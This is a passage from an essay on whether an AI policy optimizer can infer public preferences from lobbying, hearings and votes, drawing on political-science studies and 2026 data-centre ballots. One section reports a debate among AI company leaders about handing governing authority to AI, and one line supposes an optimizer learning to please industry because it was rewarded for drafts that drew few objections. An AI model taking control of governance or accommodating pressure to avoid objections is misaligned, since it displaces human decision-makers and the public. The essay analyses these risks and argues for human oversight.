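Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, reject the idea that AI could replace a bureaucracy with a machine that simply carries out its leader's wishes. Besides following orders, officials adapt rules to local circumstances that nobody at the top knows about, and they choose between aims that have no common unit. During the Depression, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. Farrell and Shalizi argue that optimization offers no objective way to make such a choice. This is a good reason not to expect an optimizer to discover welfare weights, though it could still work with weights that a council has chosen.

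Their other main argument is that training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in unusual cases, and its output may not show that a case is unusual. They cite Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at sorting public comments into broad themes but bad at spotting a rare and unexpected point. Suppose 9,999 people complain about the price of electric vans, and one mechanic mentions that the city's ambulances are converted diesel vans. A summary could easily leave out the mechanic's comment, the only one that tells the council something new.

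This weakness may be shrinking. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how advanced AI systems found critical flaws that people had missed in some of the internet's core software. But those systems could search the software itself. The optimizer has nothing comparable to search if the mechanic never writes in and no database lists the ambulances as vans.

Opponents may also know that a system harms them without being able to explain how. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain elevator owners bought wheat from farmers by grade. They then mixed good grain with bad so that the mixture just qualified for a higher grade and sold for more. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to argue against a scheme that looked purely technical. An optimizer that counted only well-argued objections would have dismissed theirs.

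Farrell and Shalizi concede that language models are very good at combining scattered knowledge, such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office and statistics gathered in Florida. That should make governments less dependent on lobbyists for facts. However, people whose careers depend on the results will try to influence the data given to the models. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central government based the amount of grain it took on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An optimizer relying on the same figures would have recommended taking the grain. Resistance from the villages would have been a sign that the figures were wrong.

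### When information becomes control

A government that relies on an industry for facts can end up letting the industry write the rules. Groll and O'Halloran say that agencies without enough expertise or staff may in effect "re-delegate" their authority to the firms they regulate. Their model also shows how an industry can get its way without lobbying the agency.

In the model, an agency proposes a rule, and the industry can then spend effort on weakening it. The industry wants a strictness of 0, and the agency wants a strictness of *x*<sub>A</sub>. The number α measures how costly effort is for the industry, and β measures how much the agency dislikes having its proposal weakened. If Congress leaves the agency enough discretion, the final strictness is

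*x*<sub>A</sub> − β / (2α),

or 0 if this is negative. Suppose *x*<sub>A</sub> is 10 and α is 1. If β is 8, the final strictness is 6, after a visible fight. If β is 20, it is 0, and the industry spends nothing on lobbying the agency, which avoids a fight by proposing what the industry wants. An optimizer could behave in the same way if its developers rewarded it for drafts that attracted few objections.

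The remedy is to accept a group's facts without accepting its demands. If electric vans really will arrive late, the optimizer should correct the date in its model and search again. It might then recommend starting the ban six months later, even though the association wanted no ban.

### A right to object

The procedural argument holds that people whom a decision will bind should have a fair chance to challenge it, even if the government learns nothing from the challenge. Courts apply the same principle when they hold trials for defendants whose guilt seems obvious. On this view, an optimizer that perfectly predicted every van owner's objections would still have to let them object.

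This goes against a common way of thinking about AI and politics. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) observe that research on using AI to improve or replace the institutions that aggregate opinions relies on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption might be that elections and hearings only collect preferences, in which case a more accurate instrument could replace them.

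Theorists of agonistic democracy, such as Chantal Mouffe, think that conflict between values is permanent and that institutions should contain it rather than try to end it. A conservative version of this view, applied to AI, holds that limits, duties and hard-won compromises give life much of its meaning, although they often hurt. A child dislikes bedtimes, so a system that minimized discomfort would abolish them, and eventually most other rules. On this view, AI should instead help communities maintain their norms and work through their own disputes.

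Taken literally, this argument would also count against markets, mediation and elections, which exist to resolve conflicts too. Its defenders can reply that people take part in those, and that the harm comes from solutions that bypass people. The argument may also be unfair to one of its targets, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky expected a lot of agreement, but the proposal doesn't depend on complete agreement, because the AI is meant to act only where people's wishes would converge.

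A more serious objection is that powerful AI could remove the conditions that make disagreement tolerable. People put up with one another partly because they need one another. The council can't keep the shops supplied without van drivers, so it has to bargain with them. If AI drove the vans, the council could ignore the drivers. Communities that kept restrictive norms might also lose out economically to those that dropped them. These are reasons to doubt that existing norms would survive, but they don't show that people would lose their right to object. If anything, people would need legal protection more once they could no longer back their objections with a blockade.

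Procedures also protect entrenched interests, because the old policy usually stays in force during a challenge. Suppose the ban's €50 million in benefits and €30 million in costs would be spread evenly over ten years. A year of appeals would cost the families €5 million and save van owners €3 million. The delivery company's share of that saving is €1.2 million, so it would gain from spending €1 million on an appeal it was certain to lose. Deadlines and legal aid would reduce this advantage. Both are compatible with the procedural argument, which supports a right to a fair hearing but not a right to win or to delay.

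### Advising and deciding

An optimizer that only advises can leave hearings and appeals to the council, but one that decides must answer objections itself, or someone must be able to overrule it. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, which people would have reason to do less if self-driving cars proved safer. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning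 "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said greater efficiency would not justify. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

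Alexandr Wang of Meta also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ball, who also works at OpenAI, says the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

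Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should govern. Their companies sell AI, so they have an interest in saying so, and what the companies build will be better evidence of their views.

A policy optimizer is hard to classify under Amodei's distinction because setting a city's vehicle rules is both a task and an act of government. The comparison with self-driving cars also fails here. Passengers choose their destination and mostly agree on what a good journey is, but van owners and the families of asthmatic children disagree about what the rules should achieve. Better predictions can't settle how much one side's losses should count against the other's.

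Advice can also become decision without anyone intending it. If the council adopts every recommendation unread, it has become the puppet government that O'Flaherty and Bhagwati describe, and the optimizer is governing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding the financial and political systems around them. Councillors who no longer understood those systems could still vote but would have no basis for refusing the advice.

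Delegating decisions is itself a policy, and it changes who will hold power later. Groll and O'Halloran note that legislatures rarely take back the discretion they have given to agencies. A council should therefore be slow to let an optimizer decide, even if the optimizer's first decisions would be excellent.

"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell (2026) contrasts two ways of using AI in government. One makes officials obey the leader more completely, which he associates with Elon Musk's campaign to cut the American civil service. The other gives officials more freedom to respond to the public. The first keeps a human in control but removes the officials who might have resisted a bad order.

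Keeping people in charge also preserves the influence of groups that already have good access to them. The delivery company may have spent years building relationships with councillors, and it would probably prefer an optimizer that only advises them. But if the optimizer made the decisions, the company would instead lobby whoever sets the welfare weights and draws up the list of allowed policies.

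## Evidence on whose preferences organized groups represent

Truman expected groups to form wherever people had enough at stake, which would mean that their positions should roughly follow what the public wants, except where a minority cares far more than the majority does. Olson expected groups to form wherever organizing was easy, so their positions should mostly follow the wishes of businesses and other small groups with a lot to gain, even where the public has more to lose.

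Most studies of this question measure only how many people are for or against a policy. This makes the two theories hard to tell apart, because a group that opposes public opinion might represent a minority that cares strongly about the issue or one that is merely rich.

### Who organizes in Washington

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider complained that the chorus in the pluralists' heaven "sings with a strong upper-class accent". The American Prospect (1992) quotes this line and his estimate that about 90 per cent of people could not get into the pressure system. According to the magazine, the pluralists were still partly right about the 1950s, when unions represented about a third of American workers outside farming.

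Schattschneider's 90 per cent was a guess, but later counts support his general point. Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba, Henry Brady and several colleagues classified the organizations in a directory of Washington lobbyists. According to Brookings' *Louder Chorus -- Same Accent*, which covers 1991 to 2011, business interests made up more than half in every year they counted. Groups representing the less privileged never made up more than 3 per cent. Public interest groups, such as environmental campaigns, and identity groups, such as women's organizations, together never reached 10 per cent.

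Spending on lobbying in Washington is even more lopsided. Boston Review puts the business share at 72 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for public interest groups, 1 per cent for unions, and less than 1 per cent for advocates for social programmes or the poor.

These counts don't measure which side anyone takes or how strongly they feel. A business majority might fit Truman's theory, since a single tax rule can cost a company millions. But weak feeling probably doesn't explain the 3 per cent, because a family that depends on food stamps has a great deal at stake when Congress debates cutting them.

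The lack of change over time is also a problem for Truman's view that groups form in response to threats. The mix of groups should have shifted as the threats did, but business kept its majority for twenty years. Schlozman, Verba and Brady report in their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) that the advantages of affluent and well-educated Americans persist across generations.

### Gilens and Page's 1,779 policy questions

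Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared groups' positions with public opinion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. He and his assistants checked whether the government made each change within four years.

The surveys recorded people's incomes, so Gilens could estimate support for each change at different income levels. He and Page used the middle of the income distribution to represent average citizens and the 90th percentile to represent economic elites. The 90th percentile is a compromise, because a household at that level earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, a comfortable income but far below a billionaire's.

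For interest groups, they started from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. The researchers recorded whether each group favoured or opposed each change, and whether it did so strongly or only somewhat. They then calculated a score for the groups' overall position:

ln(*S*<sub>F</sub> + ½*M*<sub>F</sub> + 1) − ln(*S*<sub>O</sub> + ½*M*<sub>O</sub> + 1)

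Here *S*<sub>F</sub> is the number of groups strongly in favour and *M*<sub>F</sub> the number somewhat in favour. *S*<sub>O</sub> and *M*<sub>O</sub> are the corresponding counts for opponents. The logarithms make each additional group on a side matter less than the one before. With no opponents, the first strong supporter adds 0.69 to the score and the eleventh adds 0.09.

Gilens and Page estimated how a policy's chance of adoption varied with each of the three sets of preferences, first separately and then together. They scaled every measure from 0 to 1, so a larger coefficient means a stronger relationship with policy.

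| Whose preferences | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When Gilens and Page held the support of affluent citizens and interest groups constant, support among average citizens made almost no difference to a proposal's chances of adoption (last column). Average citizens appear to have a lot of influence when their preferences are analyzed alone because they usually wanted the same things as affluent citizens.

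The other two measures, the preferences of affluent citizens and of interest groups, made a large difference. With the other preferences held at neutral, the predicted chance of adoption was about 18 per cent when one in five affluent citizens favoured a change and about 45 per cent when four in five did. For interest groups, the predicted chance was 16 per cent when five groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47 per cent when groups were strongly in favour. All three measures together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

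Gilens and Page also compared what interest groups wanted with what citizens wanted, which matters more to an optimizer trying to learn about preferences. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The correlation between average and affluent citizens' preferences was 0.78. Between average citizens and interest groups as a whole, it was 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation with average citizens' preferences was 0.12 for mass-membership groups and −0.10 for business groups.

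Some groups represented average citizens fairly well, notably unions and AARP, the association for older Americans. Groups on either side of the abortion debate took positions unrelated to average opinion, and gun owners' groups tended to oppose what the average American wanted.

Gun owners may be the kind of intense minority that worried Dahl, but the surveys can't establish this because they measured only which side people took, not how strongly they felt. The data on groups do distinguish strong from moderate positions, but this describes how firmly an organization took its position, which may differ from how much its members care.

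Intensity of preference could explain the correlation of 0.04 across all the proposals only if groups sided with passionate minorities against the majority about as often as they sided with the majority. That seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out without a measure of intensity. The simpler explanation is that groups mostly represent whoever is organized. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect on policy of mass-membership groups (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24). The average business group was no more influential than the average mass-membership group, but about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

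Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one of the listed groups took a side, opponents outnumbered supporters on 55 per cent and were outnumbered on 36 per cent. An optimizer's proposed changes are therefore likely to meet some organized resistance.

### The replies to Gilens and Page

Several political scientists thought that Gilens and Page had understated the influence of average citizens. The preferences of average and affluent citizens are so similar that it is hard to estimate statistically which group's preferences drive policy. Bashir (2015) tested this with simulated data in which he knew each group's true influence, and concluded that Gilens and Page's model was prone to underestimating the influence of average citizens by a wide margin.

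J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took a simpler approach to the same 1,779 proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that majorities of middle-income and affluent citizens agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income citizens 47 per cent.

Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), explained why middle-income people might get the policies they want even if politicians listened only to the affluent. Suppose 80 per cent of the middle and 70 per cent of the affluent favour a higher minimum wage, while 50 per cent of the middle and 40 per cent of the affluent favour a new tariff. The groups differ by ten points on each proposal, but both rank the minimum wage increase higher, so a government that started with the most popular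 proposal would adopt it first whichever group it listened to.

Gilens replied to Enns in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), arguing that people who get what they want only because the affluent want it too have no power of their own. Gilens and Page later raised a related objection to counting each group's wins and losses. If 51 per cent of the affluent and 49 per cent of middle-income people favour a proposal, this method counts a disagreement that one group wins and the other loses, although the two groups hold almost the same view.

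Gilens and Page are right that winning differs from having influence, but as their critics point out, the data can't easily isolate the influence of people who so often agree. All of these studies used the direction of opinion. The dispute concerns average and affluent citizens, so it has little bearing on interest groups and doesn't undermine the correlation of 0.04.

### Evidence from Europe

Money plays a larger part in American elections than in most European ones, so Gilens and Page's results might have been peculiar to the United States. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell tested this in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), using surveys on about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries over nearly forty years. Governments were slightly more likely to adopt policies that the rich supported than policies that the poor supported. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer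 also found unequal responsiveness in Germany, where private campaign money matters far less, and argued that money can't be the whole explanation.

These studies concern income and again measure only direction. *Public Voices in the Heterogeneous Choir?* (2019), by Linda Flöthe and Anne Rasmussen, compares lobbyists' positions with public opinion on fifty policy issues in Western Europe. Groups with broad causes agreed with the public more often than groups that defended an industry or occupation.

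Switzerland allows a sharper comparison because its citizens vote in referendums on questions that parliament has already decided. Nathalie Giger and Heike Klüver compared the votes of 448 members of parliament with the results of 118 referendums in *Voting Against Your Constituents?* (2016). Members with ties to sectional groups, such as trade associations, were more likely to vote against their constituents, while members with ties to cause groups, such as environmental organizations, were less likely to do so.

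An optimizer could use this difference. A protest from a cause group probably indicates which side the public is on better than one from a trade association does. But the trade association may still be right about how much its own members would lose.

### Intense minorities

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Seth Hill argues that ordinary competition for votes can lead politicians to side with a minority that cares more about an issue than the majority does. A majority's loss therefore does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong, and he considers explanations that blame special interests or ignorant voters incomplete.

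Suppose 6,000 residents mildly favour the diesel ban and 4,000 strongly oppose it. All of them also care about other things, such as schools and a candidate's party. If a candidate for mayor supports the ban, each resident who favours it becomes 2 percentage points more likely to vote for her, so she gains about 120 votes. Each opponent becomes 10 points less likely to vote for her, so she loses about 400. She does better by opposing the ban, even though most residents want it and nobody has given her any money.

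In general, a candidate gains from siding with the minority if

*n*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> > *n*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>,

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of people in the minority, *s*<sub>1</sub> is how far the issue shifts each one's chance of voting for her, and *n*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the same figures for the majority.

Candidates can't see how much anyone cares, so Hill gives political action an important role. People who care intensely can show it by volunteering, donating or speaking out, which people with mild preferences wouldn't bother to do. This is close to what an optimizer would want, because the candidate learns about intensity from behaviour that takes time, effort or money.

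As with organized groups, silence is harder to interpret because some people can take part more easily than others. A voter's willingness to switch candidates is also an imperfect measure of what she stands to lose. Someone who would never vote for the other party has an *s* of zero even if the ban would bankrupt her.

Hill's model assumes intensity, so it can't show how intense real minorities are. In *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, a chapter of the book, he explains that he chose the model's assumptions to rule out the existing explanations for frustrated majorities. This lets him show that intensity and electoral competition are enough by themselves to make a majority lose, but not what share of actual defeats they cause.

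Some of Gilens and Page's results fit Hill's theory but also fit others. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. In some of the cases where it did not, the other 20 per cent may have cared intensely. Gilens and Page instead point to the many places in the American system where opponents can stop a bill, and these would protect an indifferent minority as well as a passionate one.

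### Who speaks at housing meetings

Small obstacles to participating can distort political pressure even without lobbyists. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied public meetings about new housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). They read the minutes, noted who spoke and which side they took, and matched the speakers to voter records.

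About 63 per cent of speakers at the meetings opposed the project under discussion, and only about 15 per cent supported it. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. Yet in 2010, 58 per cent of Massachusetts voters rejected a proposal to repeal the state's main affordable housing law. The meetings therefore made housing look far less popular than it was at the ballot box.

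The comparison isn't perfect, because people can sincerely support affordable housing across the state and still object to a tower next door. The minutes also record only which side a speaker took, not how strongly they felt, though giving up an evening to attend is a rough signal of that.

The meetings are much less useful for judging what the future tenants would gain. These families often don't know yet that they would live in the new flats, and many of them live in another town. They could gain more from the project than any neighbour would lose and still never appear in the minutes. An optimizer could reasonably use the neighbours' comments to improve its estimate of their losses, but it would need other evidence, such as rents and waiting lists, to estimate the tenants' gains.

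### Data centres on the ballot

In the American elections of November 2026, a large and loosely organized public prevailed over a rich industry. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

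Olson's theory predicts that the industry will win. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) describes a network of political groups, with donors from the AI industry, that spent millions during the campaign but achieved little. But much of that money went to races between candidates, so this isn't a direct test of how well spending works against a local ban.

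The ballot made Olson's problem easier to overcome, because a resident who was already voting for a senator only had to mark one more box. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Someone still had to collect signatures for these measures. In Ohio, a grassroots movement called Conserve Ohio supported ten cities and villages that wanted to amend their charters, and all ten succeeded.

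Polls suggest that the towns that voted were fairly typical in their hostility to data centres, even though opponents had worked to get many of the measures on the ballot. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and in a statewide poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71 per cent of people favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

The votes showed which side people took, but not how strongly they felt. A Gallup poll from May, reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), gives a rough idea of intensity. It found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area and that 48 per cent of Americans were strongly opposed. Since most opponents described their opposition as strong, it is hard to argue that an indifferent majority was overruling a minority that cared intensely. But "strongly opposed"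 is a broad category that could include both people who were annoyed and people who planned to move house.

These opinions may also change. In *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, Kennedy (2026) found that views had worsened between January and September, but that many people remained unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. An optimizer would still have to check whether residents' fears about electricity bills and water were accurate.

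The exception to voters' opposition to these projects in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a stricter review process for large developments by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the proposal also covered other businesses and wouldn't have affected the data centre already on its way. The mayor had argued that the reviews would be too expensive for such a small city.

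On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that was already under construction, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote was on the financing, not on whether the centre would be built. With Clarksville's two measures added to McCauley's 47, voters had decided 46 of the year's 49 measures against data centres.

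The campaigners, the polls and nearly all of the ballots on data centres agreed, whereas around Boston the speakers at meetings and the voters in the referendum were on opposite sides. An optimizer would therefore have no good reason to dismiss the opposition to data centres as the work of a few well-organized people. It could treat the votes as fairly good evidence of what residents in those towns wanted, and the Gallup poll as weaker evidence that many of them cared a lot.

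An AI policy optimizer would still have to consider people who had no vote. People in other states who would benefit from cheaper AI services can't vote on a village charter in Ohio. Neither can residents of the next county, where the company might build the same data centre if the village bans it.

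## Evidence on how far organized groups change policy

Organized groups that don't represent the public do little harm if governments ignore them. To judge how much of a political constraint is due to capture by such groups, an AI policy optimizer has to estimate how policy would differ if they stopped trying to influence it. Nobody can observe this directly, so economists have inferred it from the pattern of existing policies and from the effects of particular campaigns. Their estimates range from almost no effect to a large one.

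### Tariffs for sale

In "Protection for Sale" (1994), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled tariffs as something that industries buy. Each organized industry tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible set of tariffs. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximize

β*W* + (1 − β)*C*,

where *W* is the country's total welfare in money, *C* is the total of the contributions, and β is the weight on welfare, between 0 and 1. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, give the resulting tariff for each industry as

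*t* / (1 + *t*) = [(*I* − α) / (β / (1 − β) + α)] × (*z* / *e*).

Here *t* is the tariff as a share of the world price. *I* is 1 if the industry is organized and 0 if it isn't, and α is the share of the population with a stake in some organized industry. *z* is the industry's domestic output divided by imports, and *e* is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent.

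A high *z* means the industry has a lot to gain from a higher price while the country has few imports to lose. A high *e* means a tariff does more damage, so the government sets a lower one. For an unorganized industry the formula gives a negative tariff, which is a subsidy on imports, because the members of organized industries are also consumers who want other people's products to be cheap. If everyone belonged to an organized industry, their demands would cancel out and there would be no tariffs.

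Suppose an organized industry produces four times as much as the country imports, *e* is 2, and half the population is organized. The tariff is 25 per cent if the government gives welfare 4.5 times as much weight as contributions, and about 2 per cent if it gives welfare 49.5 times as much. So an economist who sees low trade barriers and believes the model will conclude that the government cares mostly about welfare.

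In *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated that the American government in 1983 weighted welfare between 50 and 88 times as heavily as contributions. Their published version (1999) put β, welfare's share of the combined weight, between 0.981 and 0.986, or between 52 and 70 times the weight on contributions. They compared about a hundred manufacturing industries and counted an industry as organized if its campaign contributions passed a threshold. They measured protection by quotas and other barriers rather than tariffs, because governments negotiate tariffs with each other. These barriers covered 13 per cent of imports in the average industry.

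In this model, the government acts as if a dollar gained by someone in an organized industry counted 1/β times as much as a dollar gained by anyone else. Gains to organized industries therefore carried only 1.4 to 1.9 per cent more political weight, dollar for dollar. If these estimates reflected all of the industries' influence, an optimizer could nearly ignore capture in trade policy.

Other estimates give contributions more weight relative to welfare. Lopez (2008), in *Does 'Protection for Sale' Apply to the US Food Industries*, found a β as low as 0.837 for food manufacturers. At that value, welfare counts only about five times as much as contributions, and the political weight of organized industries is about 1.19.

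The measure of protection is also crude. Quotas covered 7 per cent of car imports in 1983, although Goldberg had estimated elsewhere that the limits on Japanese cars had the same effect as a tariff of about 60 per cent. Goldberg and Maggi repeated their calculation with every industry's figure doubled and then tripled, and β hardly changed. But even tripling raises the figure for cars only to 21 per cent, well below Goldberg's estimate.

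Their estimate of α implied that 84 to 88 per cent of the population had a stake in an organized industry, though in one version the margin of error ran from 41 per cent to an impossible 126 per cent. If α were very high, lobbies cancelling each other out could also explain low trade barriers. Facchini and colleagues traced part of the problem with the estimate to quotas. A tariff brings the government revenue, but under many quotas someone else, often the foreign exporter, keeps the difference in price. Once they allowed for this, they estimated that the government captured 72 to 75 per cent of that money, and α fell to a more believable level while the weight on welfare stayed high.

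Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) made a more damaging criticism in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*. They simulated an economy in which nobody buys protection from the government. An industry gets a quota if its imports pass a fixed level and it is organized, perhaps because only organized industries can manage the paperwork and the free-riding. The standard calculation, run on the simulated data, produced the pattern that economists had taken as support for Protection for Sale, including a high weight on welfare. The simulated government wasn't weighing welfare against contributions, so the estimated weight was meaningless.

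They also pointed out that the standard method uses contributions only to sort industries into organized and unorganized, and leaves the amounts out of the calculation of β. They knew of one study that did use the amounts. In it, Hiau Looi Kee, Marcelo Olarreaga and Joana Silva examined foreign lobbying for lower American tariffs and concluded that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare. Other estimates go as far as welfare counting 88 times as much as contributions, so an optimizer shouldn't plug any of them into a formula.

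### A climate bill and the stock market

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate the following year. Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 per cent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

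Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode wanted to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose from the bill without relying on the company's own claims. At the time, people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the price of the bet gave a daily estimate of its chances. Suppose the chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent and an oil company's shares fall by 1 per cent for no other apparent reason. Investors then seem to think the company would be worth about 10 per cent less if the bill passed than if it failed.

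Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, whether they expected to win or lose. Lobbying spending can therefore tell us something about how strongly shareholders care about a policy, but share prices don't reflect what workers or neighbours stand to lose.

The expected winners from the bill outspent the expected losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying by both sides combined lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent. Earlier research had valued the worldwide climate damage that the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, so the 13-percentage-point drop amounts to an expected loss of about $60 billion.

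The 13-point estimate depends on a model of how lobbying works and covers a single bill. But if it is roughly right, an optimizer could have learned something about companies' stakes from their spending, while the outcome would have misled it. Meng and Rode couldn't say why the companies that stood to lose from the bill did better, but they told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that these companies may have been better at organizing, gathering information, or lobbying on related issues.

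They also found that giving more free permits to the companies that fought this bill could improve a future bill's chances. That might be worth doing, but it would mean complying with a threat, as in the diesel ban example, rather than learning from it.

### What money bought in energy policy

Most lobbying concerns much smaller matters than Waxman–Markey. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008. She tracked individual policies instead of whole bills because Congress moves policies between bills. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill and then became law in the financial industry bailout.

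Kang grouped the main lobbying firms and associations into coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. Lobbying reports don't show how much a coalition spends on each policy, so she inferred this from a contest model much like the ones above. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. The effect was small partly because supporters and opponents undid about a fifth of each other's work, but it would have been tiny even if they hadn't.

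Lobbying was still profitable for the coalitions. Kang estimated that the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, and 0.05 per cent of $500 million is $250,000. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average return on lobbying across the four coalitions was 137 to 152 per cent.

Kang's 0.05 points and Meng and Rode's 13 conflict less than they seem to, because companies spent over two thousand times as much on Waxman–Markey as the coal coalition spent on a typical policy. Both studies also find that blocking a policy is easier than passing one. In Kang's main model, a lone opponent spending $3 million could cut a policy's chances by up to 1.2 points, while a lone supporter spending the same amount could add only 0.05. But the figure for opponents is imprecise, and the difference disappeared when she used another formula for turning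 money into influence.

Opponents of a bill can be expected to have some advantage, because the bill must survive committees, both houses and the president, and a single failure is enough to stop it. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of four stages, its overall chance is 24 per cent. An opponent who halves its chance at one stage lowers the overall chance to 12 per cent, while a supporter who makes that stage certain raises it only to 34 per cent. So when a group blocks an optimizer's proposal, its success alone is poor evidence that its members had more at stake than the proposal's supporters.

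### Charities that agree with their donors

Regulators often trust a company's claims more when a charity with no obvious stake says the same thing. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) checked how independent such charities are by matching comments on American federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of large companies' charitable foundations.

In the year after a company gave a charity money, the charity was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more like the company's than at other times when the two had commented on the same rule. When a charity the company had recently funded also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was 16 per cent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. This shift in wording is modest and may show only that the company got more of the agency's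 attention.

The sums are small by corporate standards. The average company donated $9 million a year, of which about $700,000 went to charities that commented on the same rules as the company. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), much the same team estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That was two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees, the funds they use for campaign donations.

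Bertrand and colleagues suggest that charities may be selling their comments, or that companies may be helping like-minded charities speak up. Some of their cases fit the first explanation. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The branch filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material, and the state commission cited them when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90 per cent.

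Corporate donations to charities can mislead an optimizer even when the charities sincerely hold the views they express. Suppose 20 charities have a view on a rule, five in favour of a company's position and 15 against, and none can afford to comment. If the company funds the five, the optimizer receives five seemingly independent comments supporting the company and none opposing it. Cause groups tend to be closer to public opinion than trade associations are, so an optimizer has reason to give their comments extra weight, and companies have reason to advance their positions through these groups. The optimizer would need to know who funds a charity before treating its comment as independent evidence. Tax records show foundation grants, but companies' direct gifts are much harder to trace.

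### Why so little money?

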